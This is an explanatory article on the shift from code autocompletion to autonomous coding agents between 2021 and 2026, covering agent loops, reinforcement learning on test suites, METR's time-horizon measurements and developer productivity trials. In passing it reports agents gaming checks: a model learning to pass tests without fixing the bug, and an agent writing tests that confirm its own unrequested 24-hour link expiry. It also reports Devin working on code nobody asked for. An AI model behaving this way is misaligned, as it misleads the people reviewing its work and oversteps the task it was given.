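# From code autocompletion to autonomous coding agents: what happened to the human in software development, 2021 to 2026

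## What changed between the code autocompletion of 2021 and the coding agents of 2026?

AI coding tools are programs that use a language model, a system that predicts text, to write or change software. In 2021 such a tool suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, which is why people called it autocompletion. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT came next, and by 2026 the leading tools were coding agents. An agent takes a task in ordinary English, searches an existing program, edits it, runs it, corrects errors and hands back a finished change, sometimes hours later. Typing the code was the first part of the programmer's job to move to machines. Approving code, understanding it and deciding what it should do have moved more slowly.

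### Before AI

A small task makes the differences easier to see: adding a page for people who have forgotten their password. The example is invented, but most websites need such a page. A visitor enters an email address, the site sends a link, and the link opens a form for choosing a new password. Behind the form, the program has to make up a long random code, store it with an expiry time, put it in the link, check it when the visitor returns and delete it after use. Two choices in there are easy to get wrong. Somebody has to pick how long the link stays valid, and somebody has to pick what the page shows when no account matches the address. (A message such as "no such user" lets a stranger find out who has an account.)

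In 2020 a programmer would have typed all of this herself in her copy of the site's code and run it on her own machine until it worked. She would also have added tests to the test suite, a set of small programs that run the software and check its output against expected results. One test might request a link, set the clock past the expiry time and confirm that the link no longer opens the form.

Next she would have opened a pull request. GitHub is a website where many programmers keep their code, and its help page *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch, or parallel copy of the code, into another. Merging means accepting the changes into the main code. Colleagues see the proposal as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, and can comment on any line.

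Meanwhile a server, which programmers commonly call continuous integration (CI), runs the test suite and other automatic checks on the proposed code. Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, uses the term more strictly, for the practice of merging everyone's work into the main code at least once a day and running automated tests each time. His example shows why the tests have to run again after the code's author is satisfied. He spends about an hour on a feature, then pulls in his colleagues' latest changes, and a test fails because somebody has altered a function that his new code calls. He finds and fixes the clash within minutes.

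The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change before it joins the main code. Google, which has published an account of its engineering practice, requires review for almost every change, however small. A colleague has to mark the change "looks good to me" to confirm that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. An owner of that part of the code must also approve the change, and so must someone the company has authorized to judge style in that programming language, although in most reviews one person gives all three approvals. Google cares more about whether other engineers can understand the code than about catching bugs, because people will read the code many more times than they write it.

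Plenty of software never went through this full sequence. Google describes review as "far from a universal practice". In Fowler's example, he pushes his feature straight into the main code without a pull request, and the server checks it afterwards. Someone building a site alone had no colleague to review the code. The full sequence is how careful teams worked, so comparing the agents of 2026 with a past in which everyone read all the code would be a mistake.

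### The four human roles

People have four roles in the sequence. The programmer *writes* the code, and a reviewer *approves* the change. Both *read and understand* the code well enough to say what it does and how it would behave if someone altered it. Somebody, perhaps the programmer, a manager or a customer, *decides what to build*, from whether there is a reset page to how long the link lasts.

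Before AI, these roles were hard to separate. A person who had typed the reset page line by line almost certainly knew how long the link lasted, and a reviewer at Google who approved code was stating that she had understood it. But the roles don't have to go together. Reviewers were approving diffs without reading them long before 2021. The new tools also let people get working code without writing it.

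### Autocompletion, 2021

On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggested whole lines or functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) as a programmer typed. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that the preview was an extension to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, for a small group of testers, and that a paid product would follow if the preview went well.

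Code editors had offered completion for years before Copilot. The traditional kind worked from the names and types a program already defined, according to *Historical Foundations*, University of Virginia lecture notes on coding agents. Copilot's suggestions came from Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on code from 54 million public projects on GitHub.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex on 164 short problems that the researchers wrote by hand. Each problem gave the first line of a function and an English description of what the function should do. There were 7.7 tests per problem on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and produced at least one working answer for 70.2% when given 100 attempts at each.

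The second figure depends on having tests to pick the good attempt out of the hundred. Chen and colleagues pointed out that an autocompletion tool has no tests for the code its user is typing, and that it should show her only one suggestion to avoid overwhelming her. The user therefore had to check the suggestion herself.

For the reset page, she types the name of a function that will create the link, perhaps with a comment above it. Suggested lines appear in grey after the cursor. She presses a key to accept them, or keeps typing and they disappear. Suppose the suggested lines set the link to expire after 24 hours. She sees the number because it is on the line where she is working, thinks it is too long and changes it to one hour. She makes dozens of these small decisions before the page is done. She still decides which file to open, which function to write next and when the code works,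 and the tests, pull request and review go ahead as they did in 2020.

### Chat, from late 2022

A model like Codex continued a text, so the programmer had to write the beginning of the answer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the University of Virginia's notes, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models much better at following instructions. The notes describe that shift as a precondition for interactive coding assistants.

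Now she can type "write a password-reset page for my site" into a web page and get eighty lines of code with an explanation. She copies the code into her files and runs it. It fails because the model, which has no access to her site's code, has called a mail function that doesn't exist there. She pastes the error message into the chat, gets a correction, copies that over and runs the code again. She can also ask how long a reset link should last and get a recommendation of one hour, with reasons, so the model now helps her decide what to build as well as how to write it.

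During 2023, GitHub and others put the chat in a panel inside the code editor, where the tool could send the programmer's open files along with her question. This reduced the amount of copying she had to do. She now accepted or rejected a whole answer at a time rather than a line, but she still had to find where each piece of code belonged, run the program herself, and give any error messages back to the model.

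### Agents that edit files and run commands, 2024 and 2025

A coding agent passes code and error messages between the model and the programming tools, which developers using a chatbot had to do by hand. In March 2024 Cognition Labs, a startup of ten people, announced Devin, which it presented as able to finish software tasks on its own. The announcement drew admiration and disbelief. Critics who examined one of the promotional videos objected that Devin had spent its effort on code the client in the video had not asked for.

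Two months later, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) provided firmer evidence in *SWE-agent*. They tested their own agent on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 tasks from 12 real Python projects. In each task, the system gets a problem report about a large existing program and has to change that program so that the tests pass, whereas most of the 2021 problems involved writing a single function from scratch. SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the tasks, against a previous best of 3.8%.

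That comparison flatters the agent a little or a lot, one can't tell, because the two results came from different models. On a subset of 300 tasks Yang and colleagues held the model fixed (GPT-4 Turbo, from OpenAI) and varied only what surrounded it:

| What the model had | Tasks solved | Average cost per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The likely relevant files, and one chance to write the change | 2.67% | $0.13 |
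| A loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| A loop with commands designed for language models | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The same model solved about four times as many tasks once it could act, see the result and act again, and more still with better commands. One of these simple commands showed at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and another rejected any edit that introduced a syntax error and had the model try again. Copying tools that people like did not always help. When the search command showed matches one by one, as text editors do, the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget, and it scored lower than it did with no special search command.

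The loop itself is simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for OpenAI's agent, which confusingly has the same name as the model of 2021. The model only ever produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness, does everything else:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may call, a description of the folder it is working in and of what the agent may touch there, and the user's request.
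2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to run a command.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model again, and the cycle of reply and tool call repeats.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop stops and the user gets the message.

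*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one such run by Qwen Code, an agent for an open family of models. The task is to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test to confirm the failure, reads the source files, then edits them and reruns the test until everything passes.

They also tested whether harnesses keep getting better by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. With only 50 tasks, each one is worth two percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. Having a loop made a clear difference in 2024, but the refinements across these 35 releases of one product may have added little.

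Agents became everyday products in 2025. The AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* on 24 February (Willison, 2025, *24th February 2025*). Developers start this agent from the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. It was released as a limited preview, and its stated purpose was to let developers delegate "substantial engineering tasks". OpenAI followed with a terminal version of Codex in April and a version that ran on OpenAI's servers in May.

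With one of these agents, the programmer types a two-sentence request for a password-reset page that uses the existing mail code. She watches as the agent finds the login page, opens the mail code, creates new files, writes tests and runs them. One test fails, so the agent edits a file and runs the tests again, and they pass. Depending on her settings, it may sometimes pause to ask permission to run a command. After about ten minutes, she has a diff of roughly 200 lines across six files and a short message from the agent saying that the page is ready.

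She now makes one large decision, whether to accept the change, instead of the dozens of small ones she made with autocompletion in 2021. The 24-hour expiry is on one line of the 200-line diff. The tests won't catch it, because the agent wrote them too and they check for 24 hours. She has to read the diff to find it, and nothing in the loop makes her do so. As Bolin explains, the main output is usually the code on her disk, but the turn ends with a message. The message is much quicker to read than the code. By early 2025 some people had stopped looking at the diff altogether, a habit soon called vibe coding.

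### Long and parallel runs, 2026

The agents of 2026 run on the same loop, for longer and in greater numbers. Long runs are a technical problem because every tool call adds to the prompt, and the harness resends the whole prompt each time. If each step adds about the same amount of text, by step *n* the harness has sent roughly *n*²/2 times that amount. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

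Codex deals with the repetition by reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. It deals with the limit by "compaction", which replaces the history with a much shorter stand-in once the conversation passes a certain length. In an early version the user had to start compaction by hand. Codex now does it automatically, which removes another reason for a person to be present.

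It has become easier for one developer to run many agents at once. In the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, each task gets its own isolated environment with a copy of the project, and a developer can assign several tasks at once, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. In February 2026, OpenAI released a desktop application for managing many agents over longer periods.

Coding agents' output is already large. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents opened across more than 61,000 projects in six months. The count doesn't show how many of these proposed changes the projects merged or how many anyone read.

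The reset page is now one of five tasks that the programmer gives to agents in the morning. She may not write the request herself if she can pass on a product manager's ticket. She works on something else, and when she comes back there are five pull requests, each with a summary and passing test results. She decides which to open, how closely to read them and which to merge.

She can also make a larger request. If she asks for a complete account system, with sign-up, login and everything that goes with them, the agent will probably include a password reset page because such systems have one. Nobody asked for that page, and someone would have to read the diff to know that the reset link works for 24 hours.

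None of these stages replaced the one before it. GitHub Copilot, the autocompletion tool of 2021, is also one of the five agents behind those 456,000 pull requests, and a single code editor can now offer autocompletion, chat and an agent. Many developers still work mainly with completion or chat, and others switch between all three in an afternoon. Someone counted in a survey as "using AI to code" may therefore accept a suggested line every few minutes or merge five pull requests from an agent in a morning.

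## Why did AI agents take hold in software first?

In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of AI agent activity on Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce came next, each with no more than a few percent. These figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), in which Anthropic's model Claude sorted a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by field.

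Software probably accounts for less than half of the jobs people give to agents. A coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times, and each edit counts as a call. Suppose a coding task takes ten times as many calls as a task elsewhere. Software's half of all calls would then come from one task in eleven, and a field with 5% of the calls would complete as many tasks as software. Anthropic couldn't count tasks because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. So software clearly leads in the amount of work agents do, but less clearly in the number of tasks. Anthropic later found that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

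The best-supported explanation for why AI agents took hold in software first is that a computer can check code by running it. Other explanations include the supply of public code and programmers' salaries.

### Training on code that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. ChatGPT's scores came from people's judgements of its answers. A verifiable reward is instead a score from an automatic check, and for code the obvious check is a test suite.

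The tasks came from work that programmers had already done. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, who published SWE-bench in October 2023, started with about 90,000 pull requests from open-source projects. They kept the merged pull requests that fixed a reported bug or added a requested feature and also changed the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and threw out every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left the 2,294 tasks on which Yang and colleagues later tested SWE-agent.

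One of the reports might say, for example, that a password-reset link still works after it has been used. The project's programmers would fix the bug and add a test that opens the same link twice. SWE-bench would then give the model the report and the program as it stood before the fix, but not the fix or the new test.

Tasks in SWE-bench's format can be used to train models as well as measure them. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, assembled 2,438 such tasks, each with code, an environment to run it in, tests and a written request. Training on these tasks raised their agents' success rate on two SWE-bench test sets by up to 19 percentage points.

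With reinforcement learning, practice on one bug goes like this:

1. A server starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the old version of the program, and gives the model the report.
2. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops.
3. The server runs the hidden tests on the edited program.
4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the run ended properly and every test passed, and 0 otherwise. This is the whole rule in *VerlTool* (2025), which describes a system for such training.
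5. The server discards the container and starts a fresh one for another attempt at the same bug.
6. After a batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in successful attempts become more probable and the steps in failed ones less so.

A common way to do the last step is to compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same bug. Say the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that bug. A laboratory therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that its current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

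Once someone has written a test for their own purposes, a machine can use it to grade as many attempts as the laboratory can afford, without anyone having to read the code.

A pass or a fail is not much information, though. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, point out that an agent that debugs carefully and one that stumbles on the fix get the same reward. They had the model compare its own attempts and gave a small bonus for better debugging, never enough to lift a failed attempt above a successful one. Performance improved for the two sizes of model they trained. *SWE-RM* (2025) goes further and replaces the tests during training with a model that scores a change without running it. Agents trained this way solved three percentage points more tasks at the first attempt than agents trained on test results. So test results need not be the direct source of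 the reward, although tests still decided which tasks counted as solved. (Tests can also be wrong, and a model can learn to pass them without fixing the bug.)

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, turned this into a general argument in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced. He argued that with neural networks, people can state an objective and let training search for a program that meets it, including programs they could never write by hand. Whether AI will do a task well then depends mostly on whether the result can be verified, because a model can practise a task if a machine can score its attempts. For Karpathy, this means it must be possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward them automatically.

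Fixing a bug meets all three conditions and takes little computing power. In *VerlTool*, each container started with one processor core and 2 GB of memory, less than an ordinary laptop has, and the main bottleneck was disk access while the containers started. By contrast, nobody can rerun a court trial many times with different closing speeches.

### The other explanations

The autocompletion of 2021 would hardly have worked without the public code that Codex learned from. Public code also came with a linked record of the work: the complaint, the fix, and a test that distinguishes a working fix from a broken one. Statutes, court judgments and scientific papers are also public in enormous numbers, but they mostly lack such a record, and agents for law and science didn't arrive at the same time. A published judgment, for example, records who won but provides no way to score a brief that was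 never filed.

**Mistakes are easy to undo.** Programmers use version control, software that stores every earlier version of a program, so they can discard an agent's work with one command. A sandbox, a closed-off environment, limits what the agent can damage. Claude classed only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the sample covers every field, so it can't show that software is safer than the others. The protection also ends when the code goes live, because restoring an earlier version doesn't bring back a deleted customer database. And a lawyer can discard a bad draft as easily as a programmer can, so easy undoing removes an obstacle to using agents but doesn't explain why they took hold in software first.

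Software development was already done in text. A command line takes typed text and returns text, which is what a language model handles. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was far more successful when it could use even an ordinary command line in a loop. This helps explain why agents came to office work before plumbing. It explains much less about why they came to programming before accounting, since translators and accountants also work on computers all day.

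The people who make coding agents write code for a living, so they use their own tools and notice a bad one within minutes. Anthropic says software engineers were the first to build and use agents at scale. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Quick feedback from colleagues could explain both changes, but so could better models. The same engineers also book travel and answer email, but their familiarity with those chores did not make travel and email agents common.

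Companies employ millions of programmers, pay them well and already buy tools for them, so a product that saves a few hours a week is easy to sell. But doctors, lawyers and bankers are also expensive, so wages are a good reason to invest in coding agents but don't explain why the investment paid off sooner in software.

Much of AI research is programming, so a laboratory that wants to automate its own research gains from a good coding agent even if nobody buys it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR called both figures very uncertain, and Anthropic removed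 from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

This motive can't explain Copilot, which GitHub made to sell to programmers. It does allow an unusually clean test, because laboratories want help with research judgement as well as with code. In November 2026, METR added some tasks that call for judgement, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported its new measurements. One task was to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same companies, with the same motive, had got much further on the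 part of research that a machine can check. These are only a couple of tasks, but the result is hard to explain by wages or by who the first users were.

### Mathematics and customer service

Automatic checking does not fully explain why agents took hold in software first, because mathematics has it too. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, and reinforcement learning has driven large gains there as well. In *AI #196*, a newsletter of November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He says Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one commentator's brief account of an extraordinary claim, but even a much weaker result would show that models can do well in mathematics for the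 same reason as in code, which is that a computer can check their work.

Models became good at both mathematics and software because their work could be checked, but mathematics isn't among the fields that Anthropic names after software in its count of agent activity. Demand seems to explain why people use agents more regularly for software, since few companies buy proofs and a great many need something like a password reset page.

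Customer service has plenty of buyers for AI agents but no test suite to check their answers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. That same month, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. No automatic check had caught the chatbot's mistake, but companies kept using such systems.

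A field can adopt AI without a way to verify the output. Customer service mostly adopted assistants that answer one question at a time and can pass the customer to a person. Its share of agent activity remained small, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Automatic checks probably have their greatest effect on how much work people hand over at once. An agent that works through a hundred steps will make mistakes, but a coding agent can run the tests and correct some of them before anyone looks.

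### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of that progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

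Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
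| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The first four rows are from METR (2026), as published in January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure includes this correction.

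According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative.

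She also declined to take the 12 hours literally, with good reason. The suite has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a handful of problems on which the model had done very well. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

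A 12-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person new to the project. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score the results, so the series tracks the kind of work on which verifiable rewards should help most. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score.

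Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time-horizon series with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. On real work inside the companies, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was four hours. Naam puts the full gap between benchmark-based estimates and the companies' data at more than thirtyfold. Some of it comes from how task length is measured, since an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Messier work inside the companies plausibly explains much of the rest.

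### What drove each stage

Verifiable rewards can't explain autocompletion or chat, because both came before such rewards were widely used to train coding agents. Copilot depended on a model, Codex, trained on a large amount of public code, and on a product design that made a weak model useful. Codex got most short problems wrong on the first attempt. That would have made an agent working alone useless, but it did little harm when a programmer looked at each suggestion.

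The advance in capability behind chat came from training on people's judgements, which helped in every subject and gave software no special advantage. Competition followed quickly when Google and Anthropic released their own chat assistants in March 2023.

Software moved clearly ahead of other fields in using agents. In 2024 product design made a large difference, as Yang and colleagues showed by changing only what surrounded the model. By 2025 most of the measured gain came from the models. When METR ran the same tasks in two different systems, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes in one and 270 in the other, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 59. Other models' horizons differed more between systems, by up to about a third, but this was far less than the nearly fivefold gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. Competition probably affected the timing, as Anthropic and OpenAI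 launched three coding agents between February and May 2025, but its effect is harder to measure.

Users also contributed to the longer runs of 2026. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that these stretches lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and suggests that experienced users increasingly trusted the tool with more ambitious work while the product also improved. The median stretch, however, stayed at about 45 seconds.

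## Are developers faster with AI, and can they tell?

Programmers who give agents longer tasks usually believe that this saves them time. Since 2022, researchers have tested this belief in trials that randomly select who may use AI, or on which tasks. In the first trials, programmers finished small, self-contained tasks much faster with AI. In early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took longer with AI on their own large projects but thought they had taken less time. By early 2026, most programmers were probably faster with AI, but researchers found it hard to measure by how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it.

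### The first trials

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of the programmers, chosen at random, access to Copilot, which was then an autocompletion tool. The server counted as finished when it passed twelve tests, which everyone could see. The pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less time than the 161 minutes the others took.

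Someone who needs 56% less time is working more than twice as fast, so the often-quoted "56% faster" understates this result. But the groups were small, and the confidence interval for the reduction in time ran from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft.

After an hour or so with Copilot, its users estimated that it had made them 35% more productive, which was less than their actual gain. The other group watched a one-minute promotional video about Copilot and guessed how much it would have helped them. Their average guess was also 35%.

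Later trials found smaller effects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that developers at one company were about 21% faster with AI on a set task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials of Copilot on ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

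Part of that uncertainty came from the developers' behaviour. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders eventually raised the share above 40%, but by then developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. Microsoft gave it to them in April 2023 and ended the trial early.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

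METR's researchers saw a weakness in each kind of trial. Building a small web server is unlike most programming work, and a language model has probably seen many similar programs in training. Counting pull requests at a real company avoids that problem, but a developer with AI might split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues thought this unlikely because each company has its own habits about how much work goes into a pull request.

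Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, therefore had developers define real tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed on them. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds.

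When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a chat assistant and an agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, submitted their work for the project's usual review and reported how long each task took, including any changes the reviewer wanted. METR paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

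| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which narrowly rules out no effect and comfortably rules out the 20% saving that the developers believed they had made. A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues reduced that to 19% because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

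The study considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and it slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line was needed for compatibility with older versions. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. The fifth explanation is that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed that it was slowing her down could have stopped.

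Lobentanzer (2026) is more definite in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, saying that the slowdown occurred because reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code took more time than generating it saved. That's plausible, but the recordings don't establish it. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative.

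Sixteen developers working on mature projects don't represent all programmers. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Some of their developers reported this. One had never worked with Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

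### Why they couldn't tell

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks actually took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but the developers misjudged how much difference AI made. That difference is harder to judge than the length of a task, because a programmer does each task only once. If the password-reset page takes her 70 minutes with an agent, she never observes how long it would have taken without one.

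People who have nothing to compare against may fall back on what they expected. The developers in METR's trial expected to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, so months of experience barely changed their estimate. The matching guesses of 35% in the 2022 trial fit this explanation. It would also explain why people underestimated the gain in the 2022 trial and overestimated it in METR's, which a general bias in favour of AI would not.

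Another possibility is that people mistake less effort for less time. Some of the developers said that working with AI was easier, and many kept using Cursor. With AI, the developers spent less of their time typing code and searching for information, and somewhat more doing nothing visible on screen. An hour spent this way could well feel shorter than an hour of concentrated typing. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that choosing ease over speed caused the slowdown, and their trial wasn't designed to find out why the developers misjudged it.

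Doctors have made a similar mistake with software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation. Overall, a physician's belief was unrelated to the measured change in her documentation time. The software did save some time on average, so the physicians were wrong mainly about which of them had benefited.

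### When programmers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

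METR doesn't trust either estimate and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, so refusing meant giving up less money. The trial therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

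Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and twenty without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If she submits only the first eight to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will show that AI saves her no time.

The real bias was surely smaller, and METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of about 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large gain. If developers can predict even roughly which tasks AI will help with, the tasks they held back probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted.

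Agents working in parallel make time harder to measure in a different way. A programmer might spend five minutes describing a task to an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task takes 55 minutes by the clock but 15 minutes of her attention. If she ran three agents at once, adding up the clock times would count the same 40 minutes three times. Counting only her attention requires her to remember how she divided it, and some developers told METR they found that hard to report. The first trial mostly avoided this problem because developers had to attend to its tools more often.

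METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving all participants the same fixed tasks, as in 2022. Fixed tasks would prevent participants from holding back tasks they want to use AI for, but would also revive the objection that set tasks aren't like real work.

### Speed and value

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

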